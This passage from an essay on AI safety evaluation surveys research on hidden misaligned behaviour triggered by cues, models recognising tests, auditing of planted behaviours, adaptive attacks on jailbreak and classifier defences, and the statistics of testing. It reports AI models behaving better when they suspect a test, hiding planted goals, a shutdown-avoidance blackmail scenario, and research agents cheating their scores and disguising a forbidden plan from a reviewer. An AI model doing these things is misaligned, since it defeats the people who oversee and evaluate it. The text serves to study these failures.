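One remedy is to mix the harmful examples with harmless ones. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest ordinary recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of general questions, and it was as truthful as the original model on a common benchmark. But when they changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to mention a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

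They repeated the test with insecure code and two further remedies. The cue for two of the three remedies was an instruction to write the answer inside a code template, and the cue for the third was a statement that the request was for a class.

| Remedy | Model | Misaligned answers without the cue | Misaligned answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code mixed with 80% helpful answers | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
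| 20% insecure code mixed with 80% helpful answers | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 10,000 helpful answers after the insecure code | GPT-4o | near zero | 0.41% |
| Training requests that ask for insecure code for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near zero | 7.1% |

Mixing did much less than the ordinary tests suggested. Later training on good answers came close to removing the cause as well as the signs, since the model then gave misaligned answers to only 0.41% of prompts with the cue, far below the rates in the mixed models. That was still about ten times the rate without the cue, and the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The teaching cue had almost no effect on GPT-4o, so the results vary between models.

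Some of the cues were hard to predict. In one experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, with the inoculating instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When later prompts left out that instruction, most of these models almost never gave their name as Hitler, while models trained without it did so 31% of the time. When prompts included it, the inoculated models did so nearly every time. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back in many cases. For someone who happened to use such wording, the inoculated model was worse than one trained without the instruction. With a different inoculating instruction, only very similar wording brought the persona back.

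The remaining effect was smaller when the training was more like Anthropic's. In a test with deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, GPT-4.1 given the exact inoculating instruction produced misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if it had trained on another model's answers, but 11.6% if it had trained on its own. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced the effect. Dubiński and colleagues ran small experiments with supervised training and did not test full reinforcement learning.

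The researchers could find the leftover behaviour because they knew what the harmful training data looked like and could build cues from it. They suggest that safety training reduces a general tendency to misbehave but leaves a separate tendency that depends on the context. Such remedies lower the total amount of misbehaviour, but the researchers warn that the remedies can also create a false sense of security, because a developer who does not know about the bad data is unlikely to guess the cue.

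### Recognising a test

The cue for bad behaviour may also be the absence of a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. If a model misbehaves only when it believes it is in real use, the cue is present in almost every real conversation but missing from any test the model recognises, so running more tests of the same kind would not reveal the misbehaviour.

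This possibility complicates the results of training against scheming. A scheming system behaves as its developers intend when it believes they are testing or training it, and pursues other goals when it believes they are not. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published an attempt to reduce such behaviour. They taught two OpenAI models to reason, before acting, about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from the user.

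On tests that differed from the training tasks, covert actions by the model o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%, and those by o4-mini fell from 8.7% to 0.3%. This reduction of about thirtyfold is what one would expect if the training had addressed part of the cause. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be being tested. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed such thoughts from the reasoning and rarer when they added them, so they could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests.

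Anthropic found a similar pattern inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its researchers identified internal features (patterns of activity that correspond to concepts) that had become stronger during alignment training. When they weakened the features for fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned being tested much less often and misbehaved more, according to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) adds that this happened only in some cases, in tests designed to tempt the model to misbehave.

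The simplest reading is that some of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended on suspecting a test, and that alignment training had strengthened this suspicion. But weakening a feature can have side effects. A feature for suspicious content might also help a model detect fraudulent requests from real users, so weakening it could worsen behaviour for reasons unrelated to tests.

Models that recognise they are being tested do not always change their behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on what they did. It also cites other researchers' finding that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities. A high rate of evaluation awareness therefore shows that test results might be misleading, but not how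 misleading they are.

Evaluators have begun to treat evaluation awareness as a serious problem. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, describe a case from an Anthropic report in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model. The model said so frequently that it was being tested that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) argues that evaluators need access to a model's internals, because evaluation awareness increasingly affects tests for behaviour such as deception.

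### What models leave unsaid

Evaluators usually measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions it. This count can fall while recognition rises. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, quote figures that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, obtained for two Claude models:

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
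|---|---|---|
| Mentions being tested without a prompt to do so | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Identifies the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |

The newer model was much less aware of tests than the older one by the first measure, but more than three times as aware by the second. The second measure has its own weakness, because the question may lead a model to notice clues it had not put together while answering.

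Penalising a model for what it writes in its visible reasoning can likewise make the reasoning look safer without changing the model's behaviour. Researchers have therefore tried to detect recognition from the model's internal activity.

Heidari and colleagues tested six openly available models. For each one, they found a direction in the internal activity that separated prompts labelled as tests from prompts labelled as real use, then checked whether it also separated benchmark questions from real conversations. Their score was the probability that a random benchmark question ranked as more test-like than a random real conversation, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Every model scored above 0.7 at its best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of evaluation awareness, and how test-like a prompt ranked hardly predicted which answers did.

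The internal signal that separates tests from real use may partly reflect how benchmark questions are formatted. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) controlled for formatting and found that the best open model scored only 0.622 at telling the two apart, while several models fell to about chance. A model's internal activity can therefore differ between an exam question and a chat message without the model having concluded anything about who is asking.

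In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used a more expressive method on Opus 4.6. They trained one copy of the model to describe a piece of the model's internal activity in words, and a second copy to reconstruct the activity from that description. A description scores well if the reconstruction is close to the original.

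The researchers applied the method to 16 evaluations. They generated descriptions of the model's internal activity at 50 random points in each response, and counted the response as aware if any of the descriptions referred to being tested. More than 5% of responses counted as aware on ten of the evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test. In one scenario, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. It declined, and its written reasoning did not mention a test, but one description of its internal activity read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

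Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their measure changed when that belief should. The measure was lower in real coding sessions, where they flagged only two of 50, both conversations about designing evaluations. It rose and fell as they strengthened and weakened the model's internal signals of being tested, and it tended to fall when they rewrote test questions to look like real requests. This is good evidence that the method detects something related to recognising a test. However, the method does not reliably measure how often the model recognises tests, and its descriptions often contain false details. Across the blackmail evaluation, it found less awareness of being tested than the model had openly expressed.

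Donnelly and colleagues obtained a less encouraging result. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised a test and to leave the subject out of its written reasoning. Because the symbol marked when the model had recognised a test, they could check whether existing tools predicted it from internal activity before it appeared. They tried ten simple probes of the kind Heidari's group used and two more elaborate methods, and none worked reliably.

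The symbol is an imperfect label because it mostly marked questions that looked like exam questions. It appeared in 99.7% of answers on a general knowledge exam but in only 5% on a well-known set of harmful requests. The second figure rose to 94.3% when the model was told in its instructions that it was being evaluated. The researchers built their tools from the original model and then applied them to the retrained one, which may account for some of the failures. They did not test the method that Fraser-Taliente's group used. Still, the cues were obvious, so the case should have been easy, and an evaluator who relied on these tools would have missed much of the recognition.

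Changing the tests may help more than reading the model's internals. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that evaluation awareness depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the surrounding scenario looked. Removing instructions for models to reflect on their own thinking eliminated evaluation awareness even in capable models.

### Can auditors find a hidden behaviour?

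Unlike testers, auditors look for a behaviour without knowing in advance what it is. Researchers can measure how well auditors do this by planting a behaviour in a model and not telling the auditor what it is. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models for *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country, using two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess it.

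The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model and then made ten guesses, and an audit succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best additional tool raised this to 58%. It used another model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

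The results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. More than 80% of audits with the best tool succeeded when the target had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less when the target had learned from demonstrations, and that gain largely disappeared after the stronger training against confession. Tools that read internal activity helped on the easier models but often made the auditing agent worse on the harder ones, partly because it had trouble separating useful evidence from noise.

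The auditor's tools also affected which behaviours it found. The ordinary auditor identified a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17. When it could read the results of Petri, a separate automated audit, it identified the first in 37 attempts and the second in 41.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a newer auditing technique that did better on some of these models. It worked on all seven models tested. The researchers had screened 13 AuditBench models using criteria fixed in advance, and kept the seven that showed their planted behaviour in more than half of the responses to triggering prompts and much more often than an ordinary model did. The result therefore applies to strong, consistent behaviours, and a weak tendency that appears once in a thousand conversations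 would be harder to find.

Auditors can sometimes find the reason for a behaviour as well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an AI auditor their descriptions of a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models and to hide that it was doing so. The auditor had to find the shared motive behind dozens of the model's habits, such as a preference for putting chocolate in recipes. Auditors with the descriptions succeeded more often than auditors without them, even when they could not search the training data. The method's success depended on which layer of the network it read. Descriptions from a later layer mentioned particular habits but did not reveal the motive.

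These results suggest that a behaviour which survives safety training can still be found. In these cases, however, the auditor knew that there was something to find. An auditor of a real product has to decide when to stop looking, and finding nothing may mean that the model is sound or that the tools were wrong for it. When an audit finds a bad behaviour, developers have a specific target for further training.

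### Removing ten known failures

Training can work well when developers know what they want to remove. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this on ten failures, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and prompt injection. For each failure, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, reading earlier research, proposing training methods and trying them on a small open model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

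Chen and colleagues designed the scoring so that superficial fixes would score poorly. Three to five benchmarks measured each failure in different ways, and an agent's score was the geometric mean of its progress on them. If a method closed 80% of the gap to a perfect result on two benchmarks but none of it on a third, the ordinary average would be 53%, but the geometric mean would be zero. The agents never saw the test questions, and the evaluator rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

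The best-scoring methods improved the model on all ten failures. For each failure, the trained models also outscored the untrained model on an additional benchmark that the agents did not know existed. The improvement remained when the researchers applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The trained models also did better on almost every failure in open-ended conversations with the Petri auditor, which nobody had used to choose the methods.

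This kind of evidence helps separate a real change from a learned response to one test. In the researchers' comparison, when agents worked to improve a single benchmark, the result did not carry over to others. Training on several versions of a failure seems to address more of its cause than training on one, which agrees with MacDiarmid's finding that more varied safety training worked better.

The agents also did better than people. Twenty-eight experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea. The agents had an advantage, because they could learn from about 150 scored attempts while the people could not revise their ideas. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so it is affordable to make many attempts.

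In an early trial on a much stronger system, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The agent needed only about 2,400 examples. The researchers rejected any method that measurably increased the model's awareness of being evaluated, which guards against one way the score could rise without the model improving.

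Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated to improve their scores in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier result, but some built training data that imitated a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the program that reviewed it. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. Chen and colleagues add that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

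The checks all measure behaviour, so they cannot rule out bad behaviour that appears only in response to a cue they did not include. Dubiński's models also passed broad tests but behaved badly when someone mentioned fish or asked for code. The variety of Chen's tests makes such hidden behaviour less likely. The researchers also did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive later training on other tasks. As with adversarial training, the agents could work only on failures that somebody had already found.

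## How much safety can passing tests prove?

A developer who has trained away every known failure still has to judge how much passing every test shows about the system's safety. The developer can calculate this precisely using statistics if the tests are a random sample of the situations the system will encounter in use.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in a share p of the situations it will meet, and evaluators draw n of these situations at random, each independently of the others. The system passes one test with probability 1 − p, so it passes all of them with probability

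(1 − p)^n.

If p is large, a clean run would be a surprising piece of luck. Statisticians commonly draw the line at 5% and reject any p that would produce a clean run less often than that. The largest p they cannot reject satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if a system passes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. At 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

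Ten thousand clean tests are therefore compatible with a failure rate of 0.03%. At that rate, a billion uses would produce 300,000 failures. The true number could also be zero, and the evaluators can't tell from the tests alone. To lower the bound to one failure in a billion uses, they would need three billion clean tests.

Medical researchers use the same rule when a trial finds no case of a suspected side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding no cases does not show that a treatment is harmless, and tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* says the rule also applies within subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex.

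If an AI system passes all 10,000 tests but only 100 of them were in Swahili, the bound on its failure rate for Swahili requests is 3%, a hundred times the overall bound of 0.03%. And if the grading program detects only half of the failures, the 0.03% bound covers only detected failures, so the bound on all failures doubles to 0.06%.

### A billion hours without a failure

Engineers faced this problem long before anyone tested chatbots. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement for civil aircraft of less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. Even a critical system that just met this requirement would have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft may carry many such systems.

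A billion hours is about 114,000 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also from 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to check such a rate by running the system and waiting for it to fail. Their example system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, so on average it runs for ten billion hours before it fails.

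| Copies running at once | Expected wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Even then, one failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

Testers usually repair a program when it fails, so Butler and Finelli asked whether testers could extrapolate from the improvement instead of waiting. In one program, removing six bugs cut the failure rate from 98% of inputs to 0.08%. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs in total to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

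Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because bugs that cause frequent failures are found early, leaving mostly rare ones after many repairs. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and another long run without failures seems to be the only way to become confident that it hasn't. This is a problem for AI developers because retraining a network to fix one failure can also change its behaviour in very different situations, so clean tests of the old version are weak evidence about the new one.

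Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what an observer should believe after a clean run. Suppose the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and watches the system run for t₀ hours without failing. Under their model, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

Without strong prior reasons for confidence, an observer can give even odds that a system will last as long again as it has already lasted. To give even odds on a billion more hours, the observer must first have watched it run for a billion. Strong prior reasons would shorten the wait, but most of the confidence would then come from those reasons and not from the tests. Someone who tests for a thousand hours and wants even odds on a million must essentially have believed beforehand that the system would last a million.

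A development method's good track record is only limited evidence that its next product will be safe. If the method has succeeded all n times, and the observer again started with no opinion, its chance of succeeding next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A training method that has produced eight safe models in a row would have a 90% chance of producing a ninth. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this kind of estimate probably optimistic, because it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones. A new AI model may be much more capable than the eight before it.

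Testing is still useful, and these results apply less directly to software that developers can run much faster than people use it. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, testing it to the aviation standard would take only 16 days. Language models receive inputs far more often, but developers can run many test conversations at once, so they don't have to wait the way aircraft engineers do.

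Cheap computing has changed the problem in other fields too. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, written about 20 years after the original paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found that engineers could now simulate very extensive testing. The main doubts then shift from the number of tests to their quality, such as whether the simulation is trustworthy and whether the program that marks the results is correct. They still thought that no one could demonstrate some requirements before a system went into use. But they denied that they had ever proposed a single numerical limit for all software, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence engineers can collect about it.

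### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Evaluators can learn more from a limited number of tests if they record more than a pass or a fail. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse the same request 999 times and comply once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls the probability that a request produces the unwanted behaviour the request's elicitation probability. A model may refuse two requests on the first try even though one works once in a hundred tries and the other once in a billion.

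Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, use these probabilities to predict failures in a much larger set of requests than they have tested. Their method comes from extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, the top end of the distribution has a simple shape, so researchers can predict how the maximum will grow as the sample grows.

They first turn each elicitation probability p into a score,

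ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises as p rises. They then take the ten highest scores and, for each one, work out the share S of all test requests that score at least as high. The theory predicts that these points lie close to a straight line,

log S = aψ + b.

The researchers fit the line by least squares and extend it to S = 1/n, where n is the number of requests they expect in use. The score at that point is their forecast for the most dangerous of the n requests.

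The straight line means that every tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose that factor is one half, and the worst of 100 requests has an elicitation probability of one in 100 million:

| Number of requests | Elicitation probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

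An evaluator who tried each of 1,000 requests once would almost certainly see no failures, but if they also measured the elicitation probabilities, they could see those probabilities rising and would expect failures at 100,000 requests.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They made forecasts from small samples and checked them against larger ones. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of sample sizes, 72% were. The average error on a logarithmic scale was about fiftyfold, so some forecasts missed by much more than tenfold.

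Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones, and Jones and colleagues say that these give developers a false sense of security. Their method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other harmful answers. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst request would succeed in more than half of its attempts. The researchers also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking and similar actions in multiple-choice questions. Their average error was 5 percentage points, but it was 14 on the questions where a developer most needs a forecast, those where the misaligned choice had never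 been the more likely one in the test sample.

The method depends on the test requests coming from the same distribution as the real ones. If no test request mentioned fishing, for example, the ten highest scores might not reveal that Dubiński's recipe model misbehaves when requests mention it. The forecasts would also be too low for a model that recognises tests and behaves better in them.

The researchers never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, but predicting a billion uses from 10,000 tests requires a factor of 100,000. They expect the method to work at larger scales, though checking that would require far more data than they could collect. They also assumed that people who misuse a model do not change their requests in response to what it does.

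### Why random tests say little about attackers

The rule of three can survive some difference between tests and real use. Suppose that no input is more than w times as common in use as it was in the evaluators' random draw. The failing inputs together can then be at most w times as common, so the bound on the failure rate becomes

3w/n.

With 10,000 clean tests and w = 10, the bound is 0.3% instead of 0.03%, which may still be useful. But an attacker who finds one failing input can send it every time. If the evaluators had a one-in-a-trillion chance of drawing that input, w is a trillion and the bound is far above 100%, so the clean tests place no limit on how often the attacker succeeds.

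An attack does not have to be reliable to succeed. If a request has elicitation probability p, an attacker who sends it 3/p times has about a 95% chance of it working at least once, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three. For example, a request that the model refuses 99% of the time will probably work at least once for someone who sends it 300 times.

Evaluators can respond by attacking the system themselves, but the result depends on how good their attack is. Research on image classifiers shows that people can easily overestimate a defence if they attack it badly.

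### Defences for image classifiers

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a network gets it wrong. An altered picture of a cat may look unchanged to a person while the network labels it a lorry. The usual attack calculates the gradient, which shows whether making each pixel slightly lighter or darker would increase the network's error. It then changes all the pixels a little in the direction that increases the error and repeats the process, keeping each pixel within an agreed limit of its original value.

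*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Their developers claimed, without mathematical proof, that the defences could withstand an attacker who knew everything about the network. Seven of the defences worked at least partly by making the gradient useless. Some added a step that made the gradient impossible to calculate, and others added randomness that made it unreliable. The pictures that fooled the network still existed, but the standard attack, which relies on the gradient, could no longer find them.

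Athalye and colleagues found ways to recover the gradients that guide the attack. When a defence cleaned up each image before classifying it, they calculated the gradient as if the cleaning step did nothing, which was accurate enough for the attack to work. When a defence was random, they averaged over many random draws. They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. With each defence used on its own, six of the networks classified at most 9% of the altered images correctly, and the seventh classified 55% correctly.

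Only two defences did not depend on hiding the gradient. The first was adversarial training, which trains the network on altered images. The network still classified 47% of such images correctly, while a standard network classifies about 95% of unaltered images of the same kind correctly. The new attacks did not contradict what the developers had claimed, and anyone who read that claim would have known that this partial solution often failed. The second defence, a variant of adversarial training, kept 15% accuracy against smaller changes.

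The study also gives evaluators ways to notice that an attack failed because it was faulty. An attacker who may change an image without limit should always succeed, since they could replace the cat with a lorry. If the attack still fails, it is broken, and its failure is no evidence of a strong defence. Evaluators should be equally suspicious of the attack if random changes fool the network when the gradient attack cannot, or if an attacker who can see inside the network does worse than one who cannot.

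In 2017, almost no researchers tested new defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat a particular defence, but by 2020 nearly all did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined 13 recent defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had been tested this way. They got past all 13, reducing each one's accuracy well below the original claim. Most of the defences did not improve robustness at all.

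The successful attacks were simpler than the ones the defences' developers had tried. The developers had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without considering how it would have to change to break theirs. Many had also combined their defence with adversarial training and claimed that the combination was stronger than either method, but Tramèr and colleagues found that many such combinations were weaker than adversarial training alone.

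The failure of all 13 defences does not show how often defences fail in general, because Tramèr and colleagues chose examples that illustrated different ideas. However, they chose them before knowing the results and reported all of them. They also say that some of the techniques may be useful in another form. Developers naturally struggle to test their own work, since a developer who could think of the successful attack would probably have designed the defence differently.

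RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers, tests every entry with the same combination of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 models published between 2018 and 2024 in one RobustBench category alone. Because outsiders chose the attacks, developers cannot make their models look good by testing them against weak ones. But Tramèr and colleagues found that no single attack strategy would have broken all 13 defences they studied, so a model that scores well against a fixed combination may still be vulnerable to an attack designed for it.

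Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each one needs careful fitting to its target. Five years later, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether AI agents could carry out such attacks. One agent broke 75% of defences written as exercises but only 13% of those from real research. A stronger model broke 21% of the real ones. Models have become much better at programming since early 2025, so those figures probably understate what an agent could do today. If automatic attacks cost little to run, they would help evaluators as well as attackers, because evaluators could attack every defence properly before relying on it.

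### Attacks on language models

Researchers have repeated part of this history with language models. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. Researchers have often tested defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection with a fixed list of known attacks, or with weak automated attacks that weren't designed around the defence. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) makes the same criticism of academic work on prompt injection, and notes that a well-resourced attacker who knows about a defence will probably adapt to it.

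*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reported adaptive attacks on 12 recent defences. Most of the defences' developers had originally reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Both sets of measurements can be correct, because they describe different attackers. A company that took the original results as a prediction about determined attackers would have had a false sense of security.

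Nasr and colleagues allowed themselves considerable resources. Like the repaired Go programs, these defences may still stop many casual attackers.

Some defences have held up much better. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system in which one program checks what users ask a language model and another checks what the model answers. The developers write down which kinds of content are allowed and forbidden, then generate many examples from these rules to train both programs. When the rules change, they can generate new examples and retrain the programs.

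*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) presents an improved version that judges each answer in the context of the whole conversation. Checks that need little compute screen all the traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to checks that need more. The system refuses just 0.05% of requests in real use, so its security does not come from refusing nearly everything. Red teams spent more than 1,700 hours searching for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many forbidden questions. Nobody found one that drew answers to all eight target questions with as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

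This is much stronger evidence than passing a test made of old attacks. It supports a specific claim, that people who attacked this system for 1,700 hours did not get full answers to all eight questions. An attack that got detailed answers to only three of the eight would not have counted as a success, although three answers might be enough to do harm. The developers reported the result themselves, and independent attackers might find weaknesses their red teams missed.

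Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a defence that has survived 1,700 hours of attack even odds of surviving another 1,700. This assumes that every hour of attack has the same unknown chance of success and that the observer has no other information. If 5,000 people instead attacked the defence for two hours each, it would have only about a 15% chance of surviving those 10,000 hours. These estimates are rough. Real attackers differ in skill and learn from each other, so the true chance could be much lower. It could also be higher, because many amateurs may only repeat what the red teams tried, and the developers can improve the defence during the attacks.

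## How do security engineers prepare for what their tests did not cover?

A defence that has survived 1,700 hours of attack can still fall to the next attacker, so security engineers try not to depend on having found every flaw. They design systems so that an unknown flaw does little damage, and they write down their assumptions so that others can check them. One example is a password-checking server, which receives a user name and a password over the internet and answers yes or no. Like the secure system in MIRI's dialogue, it stores only a one-way hash of each password.

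### Designing for an unknown attacker

The server's owners start with a threat model, a written account of what they want to protect and what they expect attackers to be able to do. It might cover an outsider who sends a thousand guesses a minute and a thief who copies the whole password file. It might leave out a criminal who watches a user type, because nothing inside the server can stop that. Managers at a bank that uses the server can see from this written exclusion that they need some other protection. If the owners had only called the server "secure", the managers might have assumed that it covered everything.

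In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a security professional argues for writing a threat model early, while an investor in a company that makes trading drones wants to wait until the product exists because an early model will probably be wrong. The professional replies that business plans turn out wrong too, but writing one down helps people notice when one of their beliefs has failed. For example, if a server's logs show a million guesses a minute, the owners know that their threat model is out of date.

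In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the system. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers assume that the attacker knows everything except the key. A server's owners therefore use a published hash function and keep only the passwords secret. They can replace a leaked password in a minute, but if security depended on a secret design, they would have to rebuild the server once the design leaked.

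Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), and engineers still use them. One is least privilege: give each program only the access it needs. The owners of a server can split it into a program that handles internet traffic and a checker that can read the password hashes. The first program can only send the checker a password and receive a yes or no. An attacker who takes over the first program still cannot copy the hashes, whichever flaw they used to get in.

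Another principle, fail-safe defaults, is that a system refuses access unless it has a reason to grant it. If the checker cannot read the password file, it refuses access. Saltzer and Schroeder favor this default because it exposes many failures that would otherwise stay hidden. A legitimate user who is locked out by mistake complains, and the owners fix the problem. But if a mistake lets in a stranger, the stranger keeps quiet, and the owners have false confidence in a server that seems to be working.

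### Assumptions and margins

Cryptographers often cannot prove outright that a system is secure, so they show that anyone who could break it could also solve a problem that experts have long failed to solve efficiently. In 1979, for example, Michael Rabin published an encryption function with a proof that anyone able to reverse it could also factor large numbers. Such a proof, called a reduction, replaces trust in a new design with trust in a few stated assumptions.

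The server's owners can reason in a similar way. Suppose a thief has copied the password file and wants to get into one account. The owners assume that the user's password came at random from N possibilities, and that the hash function behaves like a random function with 2^256 possible outputs. After the thief has hashed q guesses, the chance that the server would accept one of them is at most

q/N + q/2^256.

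The first term covers guessing the real password, and the second covers finding a different one with the same hash. The second term is negligible, so security depends on N and on how fast the thief can guess. The bound holds for every way of choosing the guesses, including ways nobody has thought of. It does not cover a user who picks "password" or a thief who reads the password from the server's memory during a login, because each breaks an assumption.

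Suppose passwords consist of words drawn at random from a list of 10,000, and the owners can choose a hash function that is deliberately slow to compute. The table gives the time a thief would need to try every possible password.

| Guesses per second | Three random words | Six random words |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion (fast hash, one machine) | 100 seconds | 3.2 million years |
| 10,000 (slow hash, one machine) | 3.2 years | 3.2 trillion years |
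| 10 million (slow hash, 1,000 machines) | 28 hours | 3.2 billion years |

Engineers add a safety margin because their estimates may be wrong. A bridge builder might design for several times the heaviest expected load. If the server's owners expect a thief with one machine, a slow hash and a three-word password may look sufficient, but a thief with 1,000 machines needs only a little over a day to guess it. With six words, even a thief guessing a million times faster still would need about 3,200 years. Three more words are enough for this margin because each one multiplies the thief's work by 10,000.

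### Attack teams and recovery

Since developers struggle to find flaws in their own work, the owners hire an independent team to attack the server and, following Kerckhoffs, give the team the design at the start. The team might notice that the server takes a tenth of a second to reject a wrong password for a real account, but almost no time when the account does not exist, because it has no hash to compute. An attacker could use this difference to find out who the customers are.

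The owners created this flaw when they chose a slow hash to protect the passwords. They can remove it by computing a hash for every request. Since the fix changes only a few lines of code, they can inspect everything that depends on those lines.

The owners also plan for break-ins they did not foresee. They send the logs to a second machine, where the web-facing program can add entries but not delete them, and set an alert for any address that tries thousands of accounts. If someone steals the password file, the owners rebuild the server from a clean copy and make every user choose a new password. The old passwords then no longer work on the server, though the thief may try them on other sites. A recovery plan limits the damage from overconfidence because it can still work when the owners were wrong about the rest of the design.

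### What a proof covers

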